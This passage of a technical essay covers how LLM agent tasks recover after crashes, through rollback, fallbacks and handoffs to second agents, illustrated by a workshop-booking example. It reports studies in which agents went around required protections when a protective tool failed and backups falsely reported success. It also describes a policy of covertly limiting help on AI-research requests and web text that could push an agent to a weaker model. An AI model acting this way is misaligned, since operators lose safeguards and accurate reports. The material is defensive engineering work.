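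Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which keeps a record of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, it compares each new call with that record. If the agent tries to repeat an action, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the action again. If the agent tries something different, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier action and requires an explicit decision to take a new course. It also warns the agent when it is about to reuse a spent permission.

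A language model makes the comparison because the wording may have changed, and the model can misjudge a call or be tricked. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested ACRFence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that someone also has to identify which actions are irreversible. The record should probably also include actions that can be compensated for, since a second announcement to 40 attendees causes trouble even if it can be corrected.

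### Going back without forgetting why

An agent that goes back to an earlier state and forgets what went wrong may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both the agent and its environment but keeps some of what the agent learned. A model reviews the work at intervals, or when the agent asks for help, and decides whether to go back. If so, it looks for the latest checkpoint from before the problem, to save as much good work as possible. A separate memory, unaffected by the restore, keeps the goal, facts about the environment, earlier progress and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current situation, because the restore has made them untrue.

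Yu and colleagues tested this method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. With the model DeepSeek-V3, it had an average success rate of 69.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best alternative, a plain agent. With two other models, it beat the best alternative by about three percentage points. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the plain agent succeeded in 67.9% of cases, going back alone in 69.4%, and keeping lessons alone in 70.5%. Doing both succeeded in 76.8%, so most of the benefit came from combining them.

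These tests used environments that software can fully restore, which isn't true of the workshop. The rule about what to forget would be dangerous there. After a restore, Yu and colleagues' method would stop treating "Venue A is cancelled" as current because it describes the situation before the restore, yet A would still be cancelled. For any action outside the restored environment, the harness should give the agent a current list of the action's lasting effects from the journal, along with the lessons.

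### Detours that drop a protection

An agent can also recover by finding another way to reach its goal. Suppose the workshop agent must check venue B's account number against the contract before paying, and the checking tool is down. The agent might find a payment tool that doesn't require the check. It pays the deposit and the task looks complete, but nobody knows whether the money went to the right account.

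*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers gave seven models 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protection, such as a backup before a change or a scan before an upload. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three conditions: without added faults, with faults in random places, and with faults in the tool that provided the protection. There were 756 runs in total. The researchers judged the results by what had happened to the files and data, not by the agents' reports.

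When the faults hit the protective tool, agents went on to act without the protection in 41 of 249 completed runs (16.5%). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6%), partly because those faults hit the protective tool less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still finished the task, so a test of task completion alone would have counted those 39 as successes.

Even without faults, agents skipped a required protection in about a third of runs. GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, while DeepSeek Flash preserved it in all 36. Clearer warnings didn't reliably help. In a further experiment, agents carried on in 68 runs after a tool's output correctly showed that the protection was missing. Several of the models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

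Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, applies the requirement to the action, whichever route the agent takes. Every tool that uploads a file must pass the same check, and a scan counts only for the exact version of the file that was scanned. In a separate set of 864 runs with four models, agents lost a protection 97 times without this check and never with it. A working check on every route should prevent these losses, so the number of tasks agents could still finish is more informative. When tools failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also told it which safe alternatives were available.

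### When the task may resume

The agent should not resume until someone has resolved every unknown outcome that the remaining steps depend on. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this rule in software for running long-lived agents. If a crash leaves an action's result unconfirmed, the software keeps it marked as unknown when it restarts. It may request a receipt from the outside service, if the service supports that, but it may not treat the action as if it never happened or resend the request without checking. Steps that don't depend on the unknown outcome can continue. If venue B is unreachable and its hold is about to lapse, paying again may be better than losing the room, but the organiser should make that choice, knowing that it could cost another €3,000.

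The cause of the stop also has to be gone before the agent restarts. If a malformed reply crashed the agent, restoring the checkpoint and contacting the same service will probably crash it again, and in Bob's case each restart costs $500. The harness should therefore limit automatic restarts and call a person when it reaches the limit. After an attack, the restored context may still contain the text that misled the agent, so the operator needs a checkpoint from before the agent read it. If the user has changed the instructions, the agent needs the new ones before it takes another step.

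Finally, the harness has to check permissions again when it restarts the agent, because some of those saved in the checkpoint may have expired or been withdrawn. In Zhang's design, a withdrawal overrides whatever the checkpoint restores. The harness also has to check immediately before each action, since permission can change between the restart and the next payment. Ma and colleagues ran 112 scripted cases in which permission changed or became impossible to confirm after the agent had planned its recovery. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission let every action through, while a version that checked again immediately before each action blocked all 112.

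## Choosing what takes over

Sometimes the first agent can't resume because its model is unavailable or the operator no longer trusts it. The designer has five options for handling the rest of the task: hold it and do nothing, run a fixed script, offer a reduced service, call a person, or start a second agent.

### Five fallbacks compared

| Fallback | What it needs | How fast it acts | What it can handle | How it fails |
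|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | A task already in a safe state | At once | Delay | A deadline passes while everyone waits |
| Fixed script | An accurate journal and its own credentials | Seconds | Cases its author foresaw | It meets a case nobody foresaw |
| Reduced service | A minimum worth maintaining, with fewer permissions | Seconds, if it is ready | Routine requests | Unfinished work piles up behind it |
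| Person | Someone on call with access, records and practice | Minutes to hours | Negotiation, judgement, new situations | They come too late or misread the situation |
| Second agent | A working model, limited permissions and good records | Seconds to minutes | Varied work that involves language | It makes a plausible mistake, or repeats the first agent's |

A hold works when someone can act before harm occurs. In the workshop task, a hold is enough after step 2, but after step 3 of the original order, someone has to act within a day. Even a safe hold has to include a message to someone, or the task is abandoned.

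After step 3 of the workshop task, a script can pay the €3,000 deposit and send the attendees an announcement the organiser wrote in advance. But if venue B now asks for €3,400, the script has no basis for accepting or refusing. It should stop at anything it wasn't written to handle and pass the task to a person, with the reason it stopped and the deadline.

A reduced service does something useful without finishing the task. For the workshop, the operator could withdraw the permissions to cancel, pay and send announcements, and leave a program running that answers attendees' questions from the booking record. The program doesn't secure a venue, so after step 3 it has to run alongside a script or a person. It can also mislead people if it keeps giving out venue A's address after the cancellation.

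### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have long had to choose between a component that performs well and one they can trust. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes a system that switches between the two (Crenshaw, 2008). This system, called the *Simplex architecture*, has three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

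In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program is correct but can't prove that the fast one is. The fast program runs first and is allowed only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

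In flight, the monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct, but it can predict whether the command would leave the aircraft in a condition from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The monitor allows the command if it would and rejects it if it wouldn't. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is complex and new. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

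Sha sets three conditions. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run in time, and it must work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

The monitor's test also works well for agents. Before the workshop agent cancels venue A, the harness can check whether the fallback script could still secure a venue afterwards. The script can do this only if B has confirmed the hold and the script has €3,000 and its own credentials. POLAR, which scores each call by how well someone could undo it, would allow the cancellation and then block the deposit. A Simplex-style test would allow the deposit too, because the workshop is in a safe state once B has the money, even though half of it can't be recovered. For agents, the first two conditions mean that the agent can't alter the journal and that the script can finish before the hold lapses.

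The verified controller is much harder to reproduce for AI agents. An aircraft obeys known physical laws, so engineers can calculate where the simple controller can recover. No equation predicts whether another customer will take the room at venue A, and even a flawless payment script fails if the bank rejects the transfer. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted model and an independent check but explicitly doesn't claim its formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls applying the approach to language-model agents "non-trivial" because their failures come from faulty reasoning and disregard for protocols rather than from broken hardware.

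Technical tasks are the main exception. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering work in which learned agents propose actions, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm is the trusted fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that such a fallback should use a different method from the learned component, because copies of that component can share its design faults.

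Office tasks rarely have a solver to fall back on, but unlike an aircraft, an agent doing them can often stop and wait. For many agents, a hold is therefore the closest equivalent to a safe controller. Designers can make more use of holds by ordering the steps so that waiting is safe after each one, as in the version of the workshop example where the agent cancels venue A last.

### Restoring a power grid

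A system for restoring electricity after an outage shows how a fixed fallback can work for a more complex task. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) reports tests of the system with GPT-5.4 on simulated networks. Ordinary software lists the available actions, such as reconnecting customers, repairing a line, closing a switch or starting a generator. A model combines actions from a shortlist into several plans. The software simulates each plan to check that no line is overloaded and that voltages stay within 5% of normal. A model then picks a plan, the system carries out only the first action in that plan, and the process starts again.

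If a model fails to respond, returns unreadable output or chooses something that isn't on the list, fixed rules take over. They can build plans from the same shortlist and choose the one with the highest score:

score = λ₁ × priority-weighted load restored + λ₂ × critical loads restored − λ₃ × voltage violations − λ₄ × line overloads

The operator sets the four weights, for example by raising λ₂ in an emergency to put hospitals first. Any action the rules produce must still pass the physical checks. The fallback replaces only one decision, so the model decides again at the next step.

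This works because software can list every permitted action and simulate its result. It can't do either for the workshop, where the next useful step may be to ask a venue for a favour.

The tests provide little evidence about the fallback. On the largest network, where Chowdhury and Li recorded the quality of the models' output, every response was valid, so the rules never had to take over. A separate comparison gives a rough idea of how well a system can perform without a language model. Across six combinations of network and time limit, a conventional search method restored 3% to 24% less priority-weighted load than the agents, and the gap was under 7% in five of them. The simulation also reset the network after an infeasible action, which operators of a real grid can't always do.

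### When a person takes over

A person can negotiate with a venue or realise that the workshop no longer makes sense. But someone who hasn't been following the task first has to work out where it stands. They can finish in time only if:

time to reach them + time to understand the task + time to act < time until harm

Suppose the person on call responds within 30 minutes, takes 15 minutes to read the journal and check B's ledger, and takes another 10 to pay the deposit. The venue is secure after 55 minutes, well within the 24-hour limit. If an outage stops 30 such tasks at once, the same person responds after 30 minutes, spends 25 minutes on each task, and finishes the last one 13 hours after the outage. If every hold lasted only 12 hours, three workshops would lose their venue. Sorting the queue by deadline helps only when the deadlines differ, so here the organisation needs a second person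 or a script.

The journal shortens this work, but it may not record why the agent chose venue B or what it promised the caterer. A handoff note can include both.

Human backups also gradually lose practice. If a clerk used to arrange 200 workshops a year and now handles only the 1% that the agent can't finish, the clerk will arrange two. Those two will probably be unusual cases, and by then the venue may have changed its booking site and the clerk's password may have expired. A more reliable agent therefore leaves its human backup less prepared, unless the organisation deliberately keeps people in practice.

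*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from the cloud company AWS, recommends a written manual procedure for each critical process that depends on agents. The procedure should state when to switch to manual work, the steps, the credentials and contacts needed, how long the work should take and when to return to the agent. AWS warns against storing it in a system that the same outage would take down, and against a procedure that only one or two people can follow. It recommends that staff talk through the steps every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. AWS gives no measurements of how much this helps.

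One trigger AWS suggests is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That would catch a broad outage but not a single workshop agent that stopped after cancelling venue A. The operator also needs an alert for any task that has a deadline but nobody working on it.

### When another model takes over

Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 regularly encounter a fallback that changes the model but keeps the conversation. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. If one flags a request as potentially dangerous, the system sends it to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* specifies Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

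Anthropic deliberately chose a weaker backup for Fable because the backup is meant to keep some of Fable's abilities away from people who might misuse them, not to recover from a crash. Fortune (2026) reported early company data in which at least 95% of Fable sessions needed no fallback. The classifiers still stop harmless requests, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

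If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or send it to another model themselves.

The switch can happen in the middle of an agent's task for reasons unrelated to the user, since the classifiers also check the files and web pages that the model reads. Someone who controls a web page could perhaps add text that moves a visiting agent to a weaker model.

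Developers who build their own agents also have to configure the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request must include the setting, and that developers often leave it out of retry buttons and calls that continue after a tool result. Without it, a flagged request returns only a refusal. If that happens to the workshop agent after step 3, it stops with no firm booking at either venue. The same happens when the Opus model is overloaded, so the harness needs another fallback in case this one fails.

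Sub-agents need the setting too, and when a classifier flags a sub-agent's request, only that sub-agent moves to Opus. A classifier can also interrupt a model while it is writing a tool call, in which case Bricken and colleagues tell developers to discard the unfinished call. If the call was for a payment, the harness should then record that it sent nothing, so that the backup model doesn't have to infer whether the payment went through.

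### Whether anyone notices the switch

When Fable falls back to Opus, Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the same of its newer Opus models: "All fallbacks are transparent".

When Fable launched on 9 June 2026, this didn't apply to requests for help developing frontier language models. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card, its technical report on the model, that Claude would "limit effectiveness" on such requests without notifying the user. This made Fable's own help less effective rather than silently switching the request to Opus. After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus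 4.8.

The company's pages fit this account. The guide by Bricken and colleagues, published on launch day, lists cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning as grounds for a block, but not the development of language models. Anthropic's current help page lists language model development among the grounds for a visible fallback. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. If the safeguard is hidden, a user can't tell reduced help from the model's best effort, and so has no reason to check the work or choose another tool.

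A notice shown on a screen may still not reach the software that needs it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. Bricken and colleagues add that once a conversation has moved to Opus, later responses carry no switch marker, so developers should check the usage record to see which model answered. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing software records both the model requested and the model that responded, and it can raise an error after a refusal so that nobody mistakes the refusal for an ordinary failure. A harness should likewise record in the journal which model chose each action.

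### What the weaker model can do

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without help. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that classifiers diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8%.

These results don't establish whether Opus does better when it continues Fable's work than when it starts from scratch, because the task sets differ. The classifiers chose which tasks to divert, mostly because of their subject, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined pass rate of about 21.0%, but the article gives 22.0%. A fair test would be to interrupt Fable at random points and give Opus the same tasks both with and without Fable's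 unfinished work.

The value of having any fallback is clearer. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. But Opus didn't have to work out what Fable had already done, because attempting a science question has no lasting effects, such as a cancelled booking.

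### Nineteen days without a model

A US government order of 12 June 2026 led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's other models would remain available, so an operator who had prepared a switch to Opus 4.8 could have continued with the same supplier.

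Only a refusal by a classifier triggers the built-in fallback, according to UK AISI's documentation, so it would not have made that switch. The operator needed separate software to detect that Fable was unavailable and send requests elsewhere.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access began to return on 1 July. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that access returned first on Anthropic's own services, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms had only a promise of access "as quickly as possible". An agent can therefore depend on a cloud platform as well as on the company that makes the model.

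If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, a fallback from Fable to Opus would have been useless. A backup from another company removes the dependence on Anthropic, but the operator has to open the account, set its spending limits and test it with the agent's tools beforehand. Even then, both suppliers may be subject to the same government. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 release in the same month at the US government's request. For a task that can't wait, the last fallback should work without an AI model.

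### The case for fallbacks without AI

Perez reaches a similar conclusion from a broader argument. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are normal in systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Perez argues that some attempts to stop an AI system will fail, as will some of the safeguards around it, so society should be able to withstand these failures without help from another AI system.

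Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez wants the law to require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. He also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a legal duty to maintain a defined minimum service, though not full service, when an AI-related interruption occurs. Examples include triaging patients, authorising payments and supplying water. He finds no such duty in current law. US continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking require plans for emergencies, but not the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as something that robustness "may" include.

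He would also limit the damage that any fallback has to repair. The law could require a delay before some actions become final, so that someone can still intervene. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them.

The main objection to using a script is that some of the remaining work requires judgement. Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a graceful fallback might itself need to be an agent. A bank can use fixed rules to authorise small payments during an outage, but not to deal with 5,000 customers who each describe a different problem with a failed payment. At three minutes per message, one person would need 250 hours to read them all.

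Perez's proposal answers part of this objection, because a fallback without AI can still include people, and the duty covers only a minimum service. The bank's staff can deal with the urgent cases and leave the rest for later. The objection still holds where there is more urgent work than the available people can do in time. A second agent may be justified there, provided the minimum service, such as letting customers pay for food, continues if that agent fails too.

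### A decision procedure

The designer should go through these steps before the task starts, once for every point at which it could stop:

1. If someone suspects an attack or misbehaviour, freeze the task, call a person and skip the remaining steps.
2. Establish what the user still wants and how long the task can wait. Where both finishing and undoing are acceptable, compare their costs.
3. If a tested script can complete the remaining work or bring the task to a safe state, run it.
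4. If the task is now in a safe state, hold it and tell a person what remains and by when.
5. If people depend on the service in the meantime, provide a reduced version that doesn't need the failed component.
6. If the task isn't in a safe state and a person can understand it and act before the deadline, give it to them.
7. Use a second agent only for work that is still left and can't wait. It needs a model that the original failure hasn't affected, permissions for that work alone, and an error rate in trials low enough to make finishing worthwhile.
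8. If no second agent meets those conditions, choose the hold or script with the smallest expected loss, and keep trying to reach a person.

If the workshop agent crashes after step 3, the procedure ends early. After checking that B still has the room, a script pays the deposit and sends the prepared announcement.

But suppose the workshop is on Monday, and on Friday evening B replies that a burst pipe has closed the building. A has already let its room to someone else, so someone has to find a third venue for 40 people, and nobody answers the phone. A script can't compare rooms or write to venues about access and catering, and by Saturday morning the last rooms may be gone. A second agent is worth using here because it can search, ask questions and place free holds, while the harness blocks it from paying or writing to the attendees. When the organiser wakes up, they can choose from the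 rooms on hold.

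## Handing unfinished work to a second agent

A backup agent that looks for a third venue has a job fairly separate from the first agent's. Finishing the first agent's job is harder, because that agent has already made choices and changes that the backup has to leave alone. The backup can't start again, and it can't report success just because the last recorded step succeeded.

### What the backup inherits

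*Do Not Restart* illustrates the problem with an invoice. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent proposes INV-42, the user confirms it, and the agent pays it. Another model then takes over before the receipt is sent. If the new model starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. If it picks another invoice, it overrides the user's choice. If it reports the task as complete because the payment succeeded, nobody gets the receipt.

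The backup may have to keep a choice made before the first agent has called any tool. Once the user has confirmed INV-42, the backup can't choose again, even though nothing outside the agent has changed yet. A journal of side effects alone would omit this confirmation, so the harness also has to record what the user has approved. In the workshop example, that includes the organiser's decision to use venue B.

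The paper sets three conditions for a valid continuation:

1. The backup can carry it out from the state that the first agent reached.
2. It preserves the choices the user has accepted and the effects that have already happened.
3. It completes everything the original request still requires.

In symbols, a continuation σ is valid if:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

Here s is the current state of the world, F is what is fixed, O is the set of open obligations, and ∧ means "and".

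After step 3 of the workshop task, paying venue B and emailing the attendees meets all three conditions. A plan that relies on the old booking at venue A fails the first condition, because that booking no longer exists. Moving the workshop to a cheaper venue C fails the second, and paying B without telling the attendees fails the third.

Under these conditions, the backup keeps the first agent's accepted choices, so it can also inherit that agent's errors. The conditions suit a handoff after a crash or when a model is missing, but not after a stop for suspected misbehaviour.

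### Finishing the invoice

*Do Not Restart* describes a method meant to save money. A cheap model starts the task, and a more expensive one takes over when some progress is fixed and some work is unfinished. Software around the two models controls the handover in four steps.

**The software freezes the list of obligations before the second model proposes anything.** To build the list, it reads the request, the history, the current state and the receipts. Ordinary code extracts the established facts, such as that the agent has paid INV-42, that the receipt is a file called txn7.pdf, and that the recipient's address is known. The software then compares these facts with the request and finds that the receipt still has to be sent. In some environments, code can identify the remaining obligations by matching the request to the available tools, but in customer-service conversations a model has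 to extract them. The list also specifies which further effects are allowed, which in this case include sending the receipt but not making a second payment.

Nobody can change the list after this point. If the second model wrote its own list, it could leave the receipt out of both the list and the plan, and the two would still match.

The second model then plans all the remaining work. If the software can make an isolated copy of the environment, the model can try its actions there without sending a real email. Some actions need results from earlier ones, such as checking delivery, which requires the identifier that the email service issues when it sends the email. An identifier from the copy would be wrong in the real system, so the plan stores an instruction to use the one from the real receipt. The software turns the plan into a graph of actions, their inputs and the obligations each action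 covers, but it is not allowed to add an action that the model left out.

**Check the whole plan before allowing any writes.** The software checks that the plan uses permitted tools, that every input has a known source, and that no action repeats or reverses what is fixed. It also checks that the obligations covered by the plan are exactly those on the frozen list:

cov(H) = O

where H is the graph. Suppose the plan contains only a status check and a message reporting success. Both steps are harmless, so a guard that examines calls one at a time would let them through. The whole-plan check rejects the plan because no action sends the receipt. The model can then propose another plan against the same list.

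**Only live receipts count as proof of success.** The software carries out the approved actions in order and compares each real receipt with what it expected. The task is complete only when live evidence, not success in the isolated copy, covers every obligation. If an action fails after the software has begun changing the real system, the attempt ends without undoing anything, and a later attempt needs a new list based on the new state. The harness therefore still needs its journal and compensations.

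### What the list and the checks achieved

The researchers tested the method on five sets of simulated tasks, including customer service for a shop and an airline. With GPT-5.4-mini starting and GPT-5.5 taking over, it completed 70.8% of tasks on average, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at 34.6% of the cost. The small lead doesn't mean that the handover makes GPT-5.5 better, and the combination scored two points lower than GPT-5.5 alone on the airline tasks.

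A comparison of simpler handovers is more useful for someone designing a backup. All of them used the same two models.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain takeover | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a frozen list, checking each call separately | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a frozen list and a plan for all remaining work | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Full method, with a check of the whole plan and live receipts | 70.8% | $38.80 |

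GPT-5.4-mini working alone averaged 58.5% and cost about $19. A plain takeover by a much stronger model therefore added almost nothing to the score and cost more than three times as much.

The weak point is the first step. In an audit, the frozen lists contained 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. The request implied the other six without naming the item concerned. Later checks blocked four of these cases, but the other two ended in a false report of success. Freezing the list prevents the second model from dropping an obligation, but it does not add any that were missed at the start.

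In the workshop example, the caterer could be such a case. The organiser asks the agent to move the workshop but doesn't mention lunch. The backup pays venue B, emails the attendees and has receipts for everything on its list, but the caterer still delivers lunch for 40 people to venue A. The organiser could reduce this risk by approving a list of obligations before the first agent starts. The harness would then only have to remove items as receipts arrive.

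In the same audit, none of 50 approved plans contained an unsupported write, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. The checking software intervened 124 times, always before the first live write.

These were planned handovers, mostly to a stronger model, so they don't show how well the method works after a crash or when the backup is weaker. The result also depends on the first agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started and GPT-5.6 Sol took over, the combination scored five points below Sol alone.

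### The cost of working out what happened

Before a backup can continue, it has to understand what the first agent did. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work this takes on 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. The model Qwen3.6-27B began each task. The researchers saved its work at three points: after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Not every run reached the third, so there were 181 interruption points in total.

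At each point, a backup received the half-changed code in one of four ways: alone, with the first agent's full event log (the raw trace), with a prose summary, or with structured notes under fixed headings. The backups were Qwen again, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2, with 724 takeovers each. The researchers counted agent events, meaning the model's actions and the results its tools returned.

| What came with the code | Median length of first prompt | Reduction in median events | Solved by Qwen, Gemma and Devstral |
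|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,200 characters | – | 46.4%, 42.5%, 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 87,000 characters | 57–59% | 52.5%, 49.2%, 49.2% |
| Summary | 9,800 characters | 30–46% | 51.4%, 44.2%, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 characters | 20–44% | 50.8%, 43.6%, 44.8% |

Every form of context reduced the backup agent's work, cutting the median number of events by 20% to 59%. The number of solved tasks improved less. With summaries and structured notes, the gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be chance, but Devstral's gains of about ten points were not.

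The solved rates also include 61 interruption points where the first agent had already solved the problem and the backup only had to avoid spoiling the solution. An agent that doesn't know the work is complete may keep changing it. Without context, the backups spoiled the solution in 5% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 8% with context.

At another 110 points, the work was unfinished. The backups solved 13.6% to 23.6% of these tasks with the code alone. With the best form of handoff for each model, they solved 23.6% to 28.2%, still failing on roughly three of every four. Summaries and structured notes slightly lowered Gemma's success rate. At the remaining ten points, the first agent had broken something that used to work.

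These were small models on some of the harder tasks in the collection, and current leading models would probably solve more. KC and Budathoki didn't test a backup that started again from the original code, so the results don't show whether the half-finished work helped or hindered the backup. Programmers can discard bad code and start over, but a workshop organiser can't do that once venue A is gone.

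### What to put in the handoff

The raw trace gives the backup the most information. It is about nine times as long as the notes, yet it halved the total text the backups processed because they needed fewer steps. It was especially useful once the first agent had seen a test fail, since the code doesn't show what failed or why the agent responded as it did. At those points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the code alone and 38.7% with the trace. But a trace keeps growing on a long task, and some backups spent effort separating dead ends from useful evidence.

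Notes are easier to check and reuse, but a missing detail can make them useless. In one task, only the backup given the raw trace succeeded. In another, only the backup given structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In a third, the structured notes left the test results unclear, and the backup given them failed, while the backups given the trace or the summary succeeded.

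*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared handoff formats of equal length on 739 simulated tasks. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
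| The correct target state | 85.3% |

The handoff in the last row includes much of the answer, so it isn't realistic. But the gap between 57.9% and 85.3% suggests that GPT-5.4's main difficulty was working out the current state and the remaining work from the history. Ordinary software can do part of this by reading the journal.

The advantage of structured notes is less certain than it appears in the table. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match, five of the six models they tested did worse with structured notes than with the recent transcript, although four of those five differences could be due to chance.

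A backup agent may not follow a note even when the note is accurate. In 19 tasks, the notes recorded that the first agent had already updated an address. Six models each continued all 19 tasks, and in two of the 114 continuations the backup updated the address again. Repeating that update may be harmless, but paying a deposit twice is not, so the harness itself should use the journal to block repeated actions.

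A sensible arrangement is to give the backup short structured notes and let it search the full log for details they leave out. The notes should come from the journal as far as possible.

### Transferring authority

If the first agent can still act, a handoff note may be out of date by the time the backup reads it. The operator therefore has to revoke the first agent's credentials before the backup's credentials become valid.

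Many systems assign work with a lease, a right to act that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. If the first agent crashes, its lease runs out and the harness can give the task to another agent. But Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an expired lease doesn't prove that the old holder has stopped. A program that paused because its computer ran short of memory can resume after its lease expires, and a request it sent before then can still arrive.

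The agent can't solve this by checking its lease just before it acts. In an article on locks in distributed systems, Kleppmann (2016) points out that a program can pause between the check and the action. The network can also delay a request after the program sends it. In one incident at GitHub, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time authority passes to a new holder. In Kleppmann's example, the first client holds token 33 and pauses long enough for its lease to expire. A second client gets token 34 and includes it in a write to a storage server. When the first client resumes and sends a write with token 33, the server rejects it because it has already processed a write with token 34. The documentation for etcd, a program that coordinates groups of computers, includes two small programs that demonstrate the problem and this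 solution.

If the server first receives token 34 with the second client's first write, it could still accept a late request with token 33 that arrives before that write. The harness should therefore register the new token with the receiving system during the handover, before the backup acts.

The receiving system has to check the fencing token on each request. A check by the software that assigns the work isn't enough, because that software may wrongly classify the first agent as dead. But a venue's payment page doesn't support fencing tokens, so the operator can put a gateway in front of such services and give only the gateway their passwords. Both agents send their requests to the gateway, which rejects any with an old token.

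*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes an exception for requests the first agent made earlier. The gateway may still return their saved results, as long as it starts nothing new for that agent. The paper also warns that the protection fails if two controllers can each declare a different agent to be in charge. A single record must show which agent is in charge, and it has to survive a crash. Jarmak considers one durable database sufficient for a modest number of agents.

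A gateway can't recall a request it has already passed on, and revoking the agent's password may not cancel the request either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, reproduced this in scripted tests with an already scheduled action. The late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew authority at its source. In four runs, the receiving service also blocked actions under the old authority, and the late action failed each time, including after a restart. The tests show that this kind of blocking can work, but not how many real services support it. If a service offers no way to block, query or confirm an action, and the action never expires, the harness has to treat its outcome as unclear.

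For a workshop agent that may still be running, the handover would go as follows:

1. The harness records the backup as the new holder of the task, and the gateway starts rejecting the first agent's number.
2. The operator revokes the credentials of the first agent and its sub-agents.
3. The harness finds out what happened to any calls still in progress and updates the journal.
4. The backup reads the handoff note and checks it, with permission to read but not to change anything.
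5. The harness activates the backup's credentials for the tools that the remaining work needs.

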